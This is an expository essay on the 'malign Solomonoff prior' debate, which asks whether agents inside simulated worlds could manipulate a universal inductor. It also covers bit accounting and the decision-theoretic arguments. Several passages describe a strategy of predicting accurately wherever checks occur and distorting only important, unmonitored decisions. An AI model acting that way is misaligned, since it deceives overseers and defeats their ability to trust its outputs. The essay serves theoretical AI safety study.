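# Manipulating Solomonoff predictors across a multiverse: self-locating updates, choice of language and importance of decisions

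## How a universal predictor works and why agents could influence it

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an idealised method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the data, gives short programs more weight than long ones, drops each program whose output conflicts with the data so far, and predicts with the rest. No computer can carry it out in full, because that would require determining whether each program will ever print anything more, which no general procedure can do. Theorists value it as an ideal to measure practical methods against. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, opens with Solomonoff's remark that it can serve as a kind of "Gold Standard" for induction.

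Some of these programs describe entire worlds, and some of those worlds would contain intelligent agents. Since 2016 a small literature, most of it on internet forums, has debated whether such agents could deliberately steer the predictions. The debate raises two questions, which are what an agent should do if its world may be a hypothesis in somebody else's predictor, and how much the person using the predictor should worry about being manipulated.

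### The universal prior

The method needs a universal machine: a computer that can imitate any other computer once it has the right code. Call it $U$. It reads bits from an input tape in one direction and prints bits on an output tape, and it can never go back to change what it has printed. The universal prior gives every finite string of bits $x$ the weight

$$P_U(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over the programs $p$ that make $U$ print a string beginning with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, spells out a condition that prevents double counting: if ten bits of program already suffice to print $x$, the same ten bits with extra ones tacked on do not count again.

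Each program's weight is the probability of producing it with fair coin flips, which is 1 in 1,024 for a particular 10-bit program. If the machine's input is a sequence of such flips, $P_U(x)$ is the probability that its output starts with $x$. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) still defines the distribution this way.

Prediction is ordinary conditioning. The probability that the next bit is a 1, after the data $x$, is the ratio

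$$P_U(1 \mid x) = \frac{P_U(x1)}{P_U(x)}$$

which *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* traces to Solomonoff's paper of 1964. The probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to a little less than one, because some programs print $x$ and then fall silent for ever, but a predictor can rescale them. A predictor that conditions a universal prior in this way is an inductor.

Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. Neth compares two programs, one that prints zeros forever and one that prints ten zeros and then only ones. If we give them made-up lengths of 10 and 13 bits and ignore all other programs, their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192. Both fit the data, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter program, and the inductor assigns a probability of 8/9 to another zero. If a one arrives instead, only the 13-bit program remains. The inductor learns only by eliminating programs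 that fail to fit the data, which leaves the relative odds of the remaining programs unchanged. Enough longer programs can together carry as much weight as a shorter one. For example, eight different 13-bit programs that all predicted a one would exactly balance the 10-bit program.

Adding lengths is easier than multiplying tiny fractions, so researchers express a hypothesis's weight in bits, as minus its base-2 logarithm. The two programs come to 10 and 13 bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a gap of $k$ bits means odds of $2^k$ to 1.

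Real data are noisy, and no short program predicts every bit of a camera's output, but hypotheses can still be weighed in the same way. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* shows that if a machine $T$ has a code of $\ell(T)$ bits and prints $x$ with probability $P_T(x)$ when its input is random, it contributes at least $2^{-\ell(T)} P_T(x)$ to the prior. Its penalty after the data is therefore its code length plus one bit for every bit of data that it could only predict with probability 1/2. Two hypotheses that predict the noise equally well receive the same penalty for it, which cancels out of the odds between them.

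A program's length depends on the choice of $U$, so a program may be short for one universal machine and long for another. Running time does not affect a program's weight, so a 200-bit program that needs a trillion years to print its first digit has twice the weight of a 201-bit program that finishes in a second.

### Why the shortest program may take a detour

When running time doesn't count, the shortest description of something can be very indirect. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, asks what program would best predict the next thing a certain person types. It could simulate the person and the room, or it could simulate the whole Earth or the whole universe from its beginning and then look up what the person types. Xu thinks the program that simulates the universe may well be shorter than the one that simulates the Earth, because the universe's initial state takes less text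 to describe, although finding one typist in it would need a complicated rule. His last candidate simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and prints what the person types in their simulation.

Xu takes this possibility seriously because of an invented programming language, python^10. Its interpreter shrinks each run of ten identical letters or digits to a single character, deletes all other letters and digits, and passes the result to ordinary Python. It leaves text inside quotation marks unchanged. To print "Hello, world!" directly, a programmer must write each of the five letters of "print" ten times, which gives a program of 67 characters. But Python's "exec" command runs quoted text as a program, so the programmer can instead write each of its four letters ten times and put normal Python in the quotation marks. This version takes 66 characters.

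The saving is trivial here but grows with the length of the program. A program with 1,000 letters of code takes 10,000 letters when written directly and a little over 1,000 with exec. So for nearly any task, the shortest python^10 program is a Python program wrapped in a call to exec. Xu concludes that if python^10 had a safety property that Python lacked, the shortest programs would not have it, because they would all use exec to run Python code.

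A simple universe containing agents could act like exec. The inductor's designer chose a universal machine and expects short programs to be plain descriptions of physics, but the shortest program that fits the data might produce it through a simulation run by such agents. Unlike exec, which runs whatever text it receives, agents have preferences about what happens next.

### The argument in outline

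Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the argument in a 2016 blog post. He imagined people who point a camera at the world, condition the universal prior on the bits it records, and make economically significant decisions based on the predictions.

Christiano's argument starts from the idea that a rich world can have a short description. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Its rules fit into a few characters of code in some languages, yet its patterns can carry out any computation. Christiano supposes that if a lawful world of this kind runs for long enough, life with goals will probably appear somewhere in it and spread. Agents would then control most of what happens late in that world's history.

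These agents study their own physics and find it simple. They infer that a program describing their world must have substantial weight in some universal priors, and that anyone who uses such a prior relies on them to a small degree. A program that describes a world also needs an output channel, a rule that turns some part of that world into the bits it prints. In the Game of Life this could be "read this cell every thousand steps". The agents look for channels that are short to describe and that they can control. They simulate other worlds where somebody builds an inductor, work out what data it receives, and write those data into the channel. The program then fits the camera's record as well as a true description of the camera does, so it is never eliminated. When a prediction will decide something the agents care about, they write whichever bits serve their goals.

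Agents inside a program could influence an inductor even if nobody ever runs the program, because the inductor's predictions depend on what each program would print. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist (2024) objects that the prior is uncomputable, so these agents can neither calculate it nor simulate anyone who does. Christiano interprets his own argument more loosely. He has in mind systems that reason abstractly about what the universal prior is like and act on their best guess, and he expects the agents to do the same.

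An obvious objection is that a program that copies the data up to some point and then outputs false data would be longer than one that stays accurate, since it seems to need everything the accurate program has plus an instruction to switch. Xu answers that the code contains no such instruction. It describes a world whose agents decide to be accurate now and inaccurate later, and because they reach that decision by reasoning, it adds nothing to the length of the laws of physics. This seems right, but the argument then depends on how likely the agents are to reach that decision.

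A more serious reply rests on a mathematical proof about the method. If the true sequence comes from a program of $I$ bits, then, as Hutter's paper sets out, the inductor's probability for the whole sequence can never fall below $2^{-I}$. That probability at least halves every time the inductor gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most $I$ times, however long the data run on. John Wentworth, in a review posted beneath Xu's essay, concludes that agents cannot keep any influence in the long run, because they lose weight each time they use it. He argues that the problem goes away with enough data before the first question that matters, though nobody can compute how much is enough. He adds that the proof covers only computable worlds, which do not include a world whose events depend on the inductor's own output.

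Christiano replies in the same thread that even a thousand mistakes in a billion predictions can matter if they fall on the important ones. Agents could predict accurately wherever someone will check and depart from the data only on important decisions that produce no feedback. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017), an early follow-up, gives an example in which people ask an inductor to predict what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. If they act on the prediction at once, any correction arrives a year late. Christiano grants that the issue would no longer be important if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a bad one. He also thinks it is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because it requires a predictor far weaker than the agents among its own hypotheses, and people have other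 reasons to avoid that situation.

Xu's essay, which describes itself as an exposition with little original content, made the argument widely known. Disagreement about it has continued. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong index page by abramdemski last updated in February 2026, credits the idea to Christiano and lists posts that defend it, posts that attack it, and one by Charlie Steiner, who accepts the conclusion in his title but adds that it is not a big deal.

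### An account in bits

Most of the dispute is about quantities, and a short formula holds them together. Let $I$ be the cost in bits of the intended model, the hypothesis that describes our physics and then points to the camera. Let $M$ be the cost of the agents' route to the same data. If both fit the data equally well, the odds in favour of the agents are

$$\frac{2^{-M}}{2^{-I}} = 2^{\,I-M}.$$

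The agents' cost $M$ is a sum of four items:

- the world, meaning the code for its laws and its starting state;
- the output channel, including a charge for the chance that the agents write to the wrong one;
- the motive, since only some civilisations would bother. If one in a thousand does, only a thousandth of the weight is left, which adds about 10 bits;
- the choice of a sequence to imitate. Agents who spread their efforts evenly over a million inductors give each a millionth of their weight, which adds about 20 bits.

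$M$ could be the smaller number, even though the agents' route to the camera passes through another universe, because the intended model also needs many bits. After the laws of physics, it has to single out one planet, one device on it, and the way that device turns light into bits, and nobody designed the camera to be easy to find from the laws of physics. Agents can pick a spot for their output that a short rule does single out. Their program doesn't need to contain the camera's address, because they work out the camera's data themselves, but it does need bits to specify their choice of this sequence over all the others they might have imitated. Christiano's central claim is that few bits are needed for this choice, because the agents can rule out most candidates in advance. They can ignore predictions that don't affect anything important, and inductors whose universal machine makes the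 agents' own world complicated.

Small differences in bits change the odds greatly. With a 3-bit advantage, the agents hold 8/9 of the weight. With a 10-bit advantage they hold about 99.9 per cent, and with a 10-bit disadvantage about 0.1 per cent. A given item can therefore be decisive or irrelevant, depending on the others. Suppose the agents' route would have a 30-bit advantage over the intended model if every civilisation took part. If only one in a thousand took part, the agents would lose about 10 bits but still be 20 bits ahead, with odds of about a million to one. If their initial advantage were only 5 bits, the same participation rate would put their odds at about 1 to 32.

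The formula compares two hypotheses and leaves out any third that might beat both. It also measures how much of a prediction the agents control rather than how much they distort it, and some of them may imitate the data forever. A user can't look up the motive term, because it depends on what the agents conclude they should do, and they have to guess whether anyone trusts such a predictor with a decision worth influencing. Xu points out that if reasoning led everyone to distrust the universal prior, nobody would use it and there would be nothing to manipulate.

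## What simulated agents can infer, and whether they have reason to act

Agents inside a program never see the bits it prints, because nothing on the output tape feeds back into the world the program describes. A civilisation could learn every law of its physics without observing the program's output. To work out whether anyone outside relies on them, its members have to reason from the facts that they exist and that their laws are simple.

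Philosophers call reasoning from one's own existence or position "anthropic". In writing about the universal prior, the word covers three inferences with different premises and different implications for behaviour.

### Three inferences called anthropic

Christiano explains his version with a story about humanity's distant future. People discover that their physics is extremely simple when written as a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a tape and a fixed list of internal states, perhaps as few as 22. They have also simulated vast numbers of other civilisations, and they know that about one in a million of these measures simplicity with something equivalent to Turing machines. Humanity doesn't see Turing machines as a deep or natural idea, so it is a little suspicious that the universe is a tiny one. Christiano treats the discovery as a clue that the world might be a hypothesis in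 somebody's predictor, but not as decisive evidence, because other simple structures could produce the same physics.

The next step doesn't require much confidence in that clue. The agents reason that their output could make a difference only where somebody uses an inductor for a decision that matters and that inductor gives the agents' world high weight. So they plan for those cases and ignore the rest. This is the anthropic update. A castaway who puts a message in a bottle reasons in much the same way. She may doubt that anyone will find it, but she writes it in the language of the nearest shipping route because people there could help her if they did.

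Michael Cohen, who answered Christiano's essay passage by passage, gives simulated agents nearly the opposite advice. Suppose that people somewhere run huge numbers of programs to predict their world, and stop each program as soon as it prints a wrong bit. Then anyone alive inside a running program can infer from their own existence that its output has matched the data so far. Cohen concludes that they should let their world carry on. They would gain nothing by imitating some other sequence, and a deliberate false prediction would end the simulation, so Cohen compares it to suicide. He guesses that out of 32 civilisations that tried to influence their output, 31 would be trying to survive.

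Cohen doesn't hold the premise. He thinks our universe most likely has no output tape, in which case we can't infer anything about one from our existence. Christiano doesn't accept the premise for his scenario, because nobody there is running the programs. He also assumes that the output channel hasn't started emitting when the agents make their plans, just as the intended model prints nothing until somebody builds the camera. The agents therefore have no successful record to protect. Cohen objects that a simple program would probably start printing long before life appeared, since waiting for life would take extra code.

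The remaining inference has nothing to do with manipulation. It answers the question of which observer one is likely to be, and it goes by the name UDASSA, for the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption. Wei Dai proposed the idea on a mailing list in the late 1990s, Hal Finney wrote short summaries of it, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith later gave a long and fairly critical account. In the usual version, a program that prints an observer's experiences spends $w$ bits on describing a world and $e$ bits on a rule that extracts that observer's experiences from it. The observer then gets a weight of

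$$2^{-(w+e)}.$$

Carlsmith imagines a world in which Bob sees red and Sally sees blue. Suppose the rule that picks out Bob takes 40 bits and the rule that picks out Sally takes 43. Describing the world takes the same number of bits in both cases, so someone who knows only that they are one of the two should give odds of 8 to 1 that they see red.

A believer in UDASSA should expect to live in a simple world, at an easily described place in it. That gives them no reason to think that anyone outside is reading the output, let alone to act. Carlsmith doubts that we can tell which observers UDASSA favours, because nobody knows which extraction rules are short. He also wonders why he isn't a quark, if easily described things are likelier. Dividing the program into a world and an extraction rule is itself an assumption, since the shortest program might mix the two or reuse the world's code as a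 coordinate within it.

Dai has since rejected UDASSA, but this does not weaken Christiano's argument. The two look alike because both penalize complexity in a world and in the rule that reads something out of it. In Christiano's argument, though, the penalty comes from the inductor's prior, which gives the agents' program the same weight whatever the agents believe about which observers they are likely to be.

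### One program or infinitely many

A simulated civilisation appears in infinitely many programs, which share a description of its world but differ in how they read bits out of it, so Christiano thinks it is misleading to picture the civilisation inside one program with one output. For example, one program prints the state of a particular cell and another records the most energetic collisions, and the civilisation's behaviour can change the output of both. The agents want someone who has seen the data $x$ to expect a 1, so they want the programs that print $x1$ to have more total weight than those that print $x0$, and they don't care which program is really theirs.

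We can write this down. Let $S$ be the set of programs that contain the civilisation, and let $a$ be a course of action it might take. The weight it secures for its preferred string is

$$W(a) = \sum_{p \in S,\; p \text{ prints } x1 \text{ under } a} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Cohen prefers to look at the matter from inside. He lets the inhabitants suppose that there is a correct answer to the question "which program am I in?", and has them spread their belief over the candidates in proportion to the same prior. The probability that "their" program prints $x1$ is then

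$$\frac{W(a)}{\sum_{p \in S} 2^{-\ell(p)}}.$$

The inhabitants' actions don't change the denominator, so an action that leaves the probability unchanged also leaves the total weight unchanged. This is why Cohen calls the two descriptions equivalent. The translation also works if the inhabitants care about their output only when it begins like the data behind an important decision. They could then ask for the probability of that combination instead.

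This seems right, provided that the agents' choice doesn't alter which programs contain them. But accepting the translation doesn't resolve most of the disagreement. From the inside, the probability that "my" program prints any particular string is tiny, and Cohen concludes that the agents have almost no reason to act. Christiano agrees that it may be tiny, but he compares it with the weight of the intended model, which is also tiny because it must pick out one particular camera. If the agents' programs have a total weight of $2^{-210}$ and the intended model has $2^{-220}$, the agents control 99.9 per cent of the prediction, even though both weights are negligible in absolute terms.

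### Influencing someone who only reasons about you

Agents change the prior whenever they change what their programs would print, but a user who cannot run the programs has to estimate the prior. The user therefore decides based on an opinion about how such agents would behave, and the agents need some reason to think that this opinion depends on what they do. Christiano expects many people who reject his argument to reject it at this step.

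Suppose the agents gain $B$ if the user expects them to manipulate the prediction, and that manipulation costs them $C$. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the user expects manipulation if they go ahead, and $q_0$ the probability if they don't. Acting is worthwhile when

$$(q_1 - q_0)\,B > C.$$

If the prize is worth a thousand times what the agents would give up by acting, they have reason to act when the probability of getting it is just over one in a thousand higher if they act than if they don't. Decision theories disagree about how to calculate that difference.

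Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes. If the user has thought only in general terms about what civilisations tend to do, no particular civilisation has caused the user's opinion, so $q_1$ equals $q_0$ and the agents have no reason to spend resources on manipulation. Evidential decision theory also counts what an act is evidence for. Agents who decide to manipulate learn something about how agents like them decide, and so about what a competent user will have concluded. Under functional decision theory, agents consider what would follow if their decision procedure gave a certain answer wherever anybody modelled it, which leads to a similar conclusion. Under evidential or functional decision theory, $q_1 - q_0$ can be positive, but only to the extent that the user's reasoning follows the agents' own.

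Christiano concedes that the correlation may be too weak to give agents a reason to act. If only a small fraction of civilisations find it strong enough, specifying them takes more bits, and if none do, the argument fails. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist adds that a user who thinks only about general tendencies will not notice one civilisation that departs from them, so a lone manipulator gains nothing. Any reason to act must therefore be one that many civilisations share.

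In one version of the argument, ordinary causal reasoning suffices. The user cannot simulate a civilisation for billions of years, but might simulate its early history, or just one of its members or algorithms, to see whether it commits to manipulating predictors later, and use the results to estimate the prior. A civilisation deciding whether to commit can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. If it is, its decision directly affects the user's estimate, and even a causal decision theorist has to count that effect. The difference $q_1 - q_0$ becomes, roughly, the chance of being in a simulation that the user checks. Christiano regards this as in some sense the most robust form of his argument.

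It is robust to disagreements about decision theory, but it requires more in other respects. The commitment has to be binding, because users have no reason to expect manipulation from a civilisation that would drop its promise once it had passed the stage that users have enough compute to simulate. The user also has to keep relying on the prior after discovering that civilisations are promising to manipulate it.

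A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a reassessment from 2025, suggests that a good decision theory would have the user refuse to respond to the agents' interference. The agents interfere only if interference works, so a user whose policy is never to respond gives them no reason to start. Another commenter replies that a decision theory needs beliefs to work with, and that beliefs the agents have shaped look to the user like facts about the world rather than interference. This reply applies fully to an inductor on its own, which conditions on data and has no policy to adopt. It is weaker against a user who has just examined the agents' commitments, because that user knows where the suspect predictions come from.

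### Whether the influence is worth the expense

Even agents who accept that they could influence someone might not find it worthwhile. The forum commenter X4vier argues that they must simulate many kinds of universe, find the places where somebody trusts an inductor with a momentous decision, and perhaps simulate their own universe to learn which channels are worth controlling. In return they get what X4vier calls "a pretty measly influence over our beliefs", because they compete with similar agents who want different things. All this simulation uses up the agents' computing power, even though the inductor ignores running time, and they might prefer to use that power to simulate happy copies of themselves.

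*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that agents would need to do most of this work only once, however many universes they hoped to influence. Some universes would also have far more computing power than others, and their inhabitants might find it easy to predict what happens in simpler ones. Xu allows that the work would increase steeply if the way people use the prior depended on precise historical detail.

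Christiano sees the main difficulty in the same place. He expects the search for important inductors to be manageable, though he admits that his original essay didn't argue for this. Matching the intended model's accuracy would be harder if it required an exact simulation of history. If such a simulation is too hard, the true universal prior might be harmless once conditioned on enough real data. But a system that only reasons about the prior can't check whether the agents' imitation is historically exact any better than the agents can, so their difficulty doesn't protect it.

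The agents can also use fewer resources by attempting manipulation only some of the time. A civilisation that makes the attempt with a probability of 1 per cent uses 1 per cent of the resources on average and loses only about 7 bits of weight. Cohen objects that randomising reduces the benefit as well. If a pair of shoes is too expensive at $100, buying it with a probability of 1 per cent costs one dollar on average but yields only a hundredth of a pair. Christiano replies that influence doesn't shrink in proportion to weight. Agents who start with a thousand times the weight of the intended model control 99.9 per cent of the prediction, and if they act half the time, they still control 99.8 per cent. By the same arithmetic, acting one time in a hundred would leave them with ten times the weight of the intended model and control of about 91 per cent of the prediction.

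The discount holds only under two conditions. The agents' hypothesis must start well ahead of every other hypothesis, including those that contain rival agents. The user's estimate must also respond to the agents' probability of acting, so the agents must have settled their policy early enough, or made it predictable enough, for the user to take it into account. The discount therefore depends on the link between the agents' choice and the user's opinion, as does the rest of the argument.

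X4vier's point about opposing values suggests that competing agents' efforts might cancel out. Xu argues that they might not, because weight falls so fast with complexity that the simplest civilisation may dominate any given inductor, and because different civilisations will care about different decisions. Even a hundred equally powerful rivals could each act with a probability of 1 per cent and expect a hundredth of the prize. Christiano expects the agents to bargain and use their joint influence for a compromise, though he describes this as a minority view.

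He also argues from equilibrium. If few civilisations took part, the prior would be largely unmanipulated and each newcomer could gain a great deal, so more would join. If so many took part that newcomers could gain little, manipulators would already hold most of the weight in the prior. Either way, he concludes, the user ends up with a manipulated prior. The argument fails if the simulations use more resources than even an unopposed manipulator could gain, because then no civilisation would join.

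### Approximations inside approximations

These replies assume that the agents can study the users they hope to influence. Real users can only approximate the prior, as Neth notes, and the agents can influence that approximation only if it takes their program into account.

nostalgebraist follows this round the loop. The agents simulate the user's world. It contains the user's predictor, which runs many programs, among them the program that describes the agents' world. That world contains the agents' simulation, and so on without end. At every level, galaxies and programs that have no bearing on the question have to run alongside the part that does, so each copy runs more slowly than the one around it. By the time the agents' simulation reached the moment when the user's predictor read a bit from their world, that moment would lie in their own past, too late for them to choose the bit.

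Simulated agents could try to infer what the user will do without simulating it. nostalgebraist thinks this might work for finding the channel, since a channel that the predictor has used once will probably be used again. Deciding what to write is much harder, because it requires forecasting another world's affairs over an extremely long period. He adds that people who need answers in practice will favour programs that finish quickly. Agents in a slow universe would then have almost no weight in a practical predictor, even though they could understand it. They could influence the ideal prior, but they could not understand it well enough to use that influence.

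Replies in the same thread argue that one can steer a process without simulating it in full. One commenter compares the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how officials decide whom to trust and take advantage of this without building a copy of the government and hiring nine clones. Another commenter imagines several people who each receive different facts about a pyramid and have to find its volume. If they are all good at geometry, anyone else who is good at it can work out which of them have enough information, without modelling their minds. Perhaps the agents could reason in this way about what any competent user or rival would conclude.

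nostalgebraist suspects that the universal prior poses a singular perturbation problem, in which any error above zero in the assumptions changes the kind of answer one gets, rather than just shifting the answer slightly. For example, the thin layer of air that clings to an aircraft's wing takes up almost no space, but a calculation that leaves it out can be badly wrong about the forces. If the agents could consult the exact prior, there would be a single loop to make consistent. Since they can only approximate it, the user they model also has an approximation, which contains agents with a cruder one, and so on. Nobody has shown that this series converges.

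His main opponent in the thread agrees that this is the crux and thinks, without great confidence, that the errors are probably harmless. A chess program that looks ahead plays quite well even if it models both sides as moving at random after a certain depth, so crude assumptions at the deeper levels needn't ruin the decision at the top level. The comparison is encouraging, but a chess program's shortcut can be tested over many games, while the agents never get any feedback.

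Reflective oracles might offer a way to avoid the regress. These are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. They avoid contradiction by answering at random where no definite answer would be consistent. With such an oracle, agents and users could reason about each other exactly. One commenter suspects that it would be of little use to the agents. If they look up what they are going to do and then do the opposite, the oracle can only answer at random. If they go along with the prediction, many answers may be consistent, with no way to tell which the oracle will give. The reply is that narrowing down the possible actions can still convey a lot of information. If only 2 out of $2^{100}$ possible actions are consistent, learning that the action is one of those two conveys 99 bits. Both sides say that they would need a formal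 model to settle the matter, and neither has one. The 2025 reassessment lists a related obstacle, that civilisations in computable worlds have no such oracle and may find it difficult to reason about one another.

The slowdown is a serious problem for agents who plan to find the answer by simulation, but much less so for agents who reason abstractly, which is what Christiano has in mind. However, the less each side simulates the other, the less either can causally affect what the other believes. Agents who avoid the regress by reasoning abstractly therefore have to rely on correlation for their reason to act.

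### If everyone distrusts the prior

The remaining objection is that the people who might use universal priors can work out, as the simulated agents can, that these priors are open to manipulation. Everyone might then distrust the prior, leaving nothing to manipulate, as Xu points out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. He treats our reasoning as evidence of what other civilisations will conclude, but he thinks this symmetry breaks down if civilisations in some universes fail to notice the danger or can't coordinate to avoid it. For example, somebody in a universe with enormous computing power might start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as anyone had thought of it, before anyone had worked out the danger.

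nostalgebraist argues for a more optimistic kind of symmetry. If the people who use the prior and the agents who might manipulate it all live in computable worlds, and all use it to work out where they are, each of them is a possible victim. An agent that decides to deceive is in effect deciding that beings who reason like it will deceive, and so that others will deceive it. Nobody wants that, and manipulation costs resources as well, so agents who see the connection will leave the prior alone. They can then trust it without any special precautions. For manipulation to pay, something has to separate the deceivers from the deceived.

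One of his respondents proposes such a difference. The victims might be powerful but naive systems that reason causally and never check whether their best hypothesis contains someone who wants to mislead them. Such systems may be rare, because designers who know about the problem would avoid building them, or there may be whole worlds of them that no one warned. The respondent had expected universal distrust to keep everyone safe, but accepts that universal trust could too.

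Both outcomes depend on how closely the parties' choices are linked. If everyone trusts the prior, an agent whose decision has no bearing on anyone else's has a strong incentive to manipulate it, since everyone else is a potential victim and the agent need not expect others to do the same. If nobody trusts the prior, a newcomer who starts using it may still be manipulated, even if no one seems to be manipulating it. Agents who plan for the cases in which their decisions would matter are planning for such a newcomer, and may have prepared long before it appears.

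## How the importance of decisions changes the answer

To influence a predictor, simulated agents have to reproduce the data it has received, and they can't do that for every predictor at once. If they chose evenly among all the predictions anyone ever makes, specifying the choice alone could take more bits than are needed to specify the camera's location in the intended model. The importance update reduces this number, because the agents leave out predictions that affect nothing they care about and favour the ones with the most at stake.

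### Imitating the sequences that matter

Christiano states the idea with two probability distributions. One, $p$, is the universal prior in a particular programming language. The other, $q$, describes the sequences of data that predictors receive across the multiverse, which here means all the worlds the agents take into account. To sample from $q$, we pick a place where a civilisation uses $p$ to do something important, with probability proportional to the importance of that use, and take the sequence the predictor there receives.

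Agents can imitate $q$ by making the same random pick, working out what data the chosen predictor will receive, and writing those data to their output channel. The universal prior allows random picks because a program can include extra bits that determine the outcomes of chance events in the world it describes. If one use has 1/1,024 of the total importance, the agents pick it in 1/1,024 of their programs by weight, so specifying its sequence takes another 10 bits.

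Christiano's claim is that no distribution predicts the important sequences better than $q$ does on average. He measures this with the log score. A distribution that gives the data $x$ a probability of $r(x)$ scores $\log_2 r(x)$, so its score drops by one bit each time that probability halves. When $x$ really does come from $q$, the average gap between the score of $q$ and the score of a rival $r$ is

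$$\sum_x q(x)\,\log_2\frac{q(x)}{r(x)} = D(q\,\|\,r) \;\ge\; 0.$$

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly $r$ approximates $q$. It can't be negative, because the logarithm is concave, so the average of $\log_2(r/q)$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $r/q$. The average of $r/q$ is the total probability $r$ gives to sequences that can occur under $q$, which is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero. The divergence averages $\log_2(q/r)$ instead, which reverses the sign.

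The result carries over to the agents' weight. Suppose the programs whose agents imitate $q$ start with a share of $2^{-c}$ of the prior. After the data $x$, their share is $2^{-c}\,q(x)/p(x)$, and the average of its logarithm over all important uses is

$$-c + D(q\,\|\,p).$$

The divergence is zero before any data arrive and never falls as the sequences get longer, so the average logarithm of the agents' share never falls either. This average can rise by at most $c$ bits, because a share can't exceed 1.

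These results hold on average over the important uses of $p$, but not necessarily for each one. Suppose users who receive a sequence A have three quarters of the total importance, and users who receive a sequence B have the other quarter. A rival that gives A a probability of 15/16 and B a probability of 1/16 beats $q$ by about 0.3 bits on A and loses by 2 bits on B. The rival is therefore about 0.26 bits worse on average, even though it does better for the users with most of the importance.

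The intended model for one camera is an extreme rival of this kind. It gives no probability to any other important sequence, so its average score is as bad as a score can be, yet it beats $q$ on the one sequence its user cares about. Leaving aside noise that both hypotheses predict equally well, that user has to compare the $I$ bits of the intended model with the agents' total of

$$c + \log_2\frac{1}{q(x)}.$$

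The log-score argument can't settle this comparison, which depends on how large a share of $q$ the user's own sequence has.

The argument also assumes that the agents succeed in imitating $q$. Cohen accepts the growth in weight only for agents who control their program's whole output and deliberately make it resemble a sample from $q$, and he doubts that such agents have much weight initially. Even capable agents would have only an estimate of $q$. If they underestimate the probability of a use's sequence under $q$ by a factor of 1,000, they need about 10 more bits than they should to specify it. Once they distort a prediction, they are no longer imitating $q$, so the result applies only while they are gaining weight.

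Since $p$ is uncomputable, $q$ would have nothing to average over if using $p$ required calculating it exactly. So a system that merely reasons about $p$ and acts on its conclusions must also count as using $p$.

### Why a pivotal decision can be cheap to pick out

Agents can match a camera's data using fewer bits than the intended model, which has to specify the camera's exact location, partly because they predict badly elsewhere. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* notes that no method of prediction beats the universal prior across every possible distribution over strings, so the agents can't predict well everywhere. But they can give up accuracy in lifeless worlds, for example, and use the probability this frees for worlds that have resources and where someone relies on the prior for an important decision.

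Vladimir Mikulik clarifies Christiano's argument using two strings that begin the same way. $S$ continues as the real data will, while $S'$ departs from the real data at a point where somebody is about to make a pivotal decision. Describing $S'$ directly might take many bits. But a much shorter program could contain a reasoner with unlimited time, which searches through possible worlds for beginnings that people are using to make pivotal decisions. Only a few beginnings survive the search, so specifying the one the reasoner chose takes few bits. The reasoner then continues that beginning with whatever serves its goals, and $S'$ gets far more weight than its direct description would give it.

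One commenter objected that to target the shared beginning of $S$ and $S'$, the agent would seem to need all the information that specifies $S$, plus some extra to specify the agent itself. Christiano replied that the agent only has to sample from the strings it wants to influence. The program then needs bits only to specify which of those strings the agent picks. If one string in a quadrillion is important, this saves about 50 bits.

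The commenter then argued that if importance narrows the field so much, there should be a simple reason why a prediction is important, and that reason should lead to a short description of the data with no agent in it. Christiano replied that a camera that guides a robot's decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, just more important. This is a good answer for the intended model. The laws of physics contain no notion of importance, so a program that starts from them and points to a camera needs the same number of bits whether the camera guides a government's decisions or monitors a car park. Importance doesn't reduce that number unless the designer builds importance weighting into the inductor itself. The answer is less conclusive against a short program that looks for important predictions without using agents, since narrowing the field this way would save it as many bits as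 it saves a program that uses them.

Mikulik adds that some agents may prefer the true continuation and would use their weight to support $S$. He doesn't know whether $S$ or $S'$ would get more weight overall. Even if the prediction is correct, most of the weight behind it could come from programs that contain agents, and the weights would then give little information about the world that produced the data.

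### How many bits the restriction saves

For the importance update, Xu suggests that "conservatively, perhaps" 1 decision in 1,000 is important in the relevant sense. This lets the agents give each important decision 1,000 times the weight it would otherwise get, which saves about 10 bits. He doesn't derive the figure from data or say how much would have to be at stake for a decision to qualify. Christiano's one in a quadrillion is likewise only an example. The two figures don't really conflict, because Xu is counting decisions that people make with the universal prior, while Christiano is counting strings in general, most of which nobody uses for anything.

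A saving also has to be a saving on something. Suppose there are $N$ predictions and a fraction $f$ of them are important. Choosing evenly among all of them costs $\log_2 N$ bits, and choosing evenly among the important ones costs

$$\log_2(fN) = \log_2 N - \log_2\frac{1}{f}.$$

Xu's guess is about $f$, so it implies that the agents need 10 fewer bits than they otherwise would. We can't say how many they still need without some idea of $N$.

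For this reason Christiano, in his exchange with Cohen, says the number to estimate is the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictions the manipulators want to influence. Cohen had expressed the same quantity as the bits needed to specify a camera on Earth minus the bits saved by the anthropic update. Christiano finds it awkward to treat a rather small number as the difference between two giant ones. If the camera took 300 bits to specify and the update saved 290, a 5 per cent error in the 300 would be 15 bits, which is larger than the 10-bit difference. Counting the predictions directly avoids this problem, although nobody has a reliable count either.

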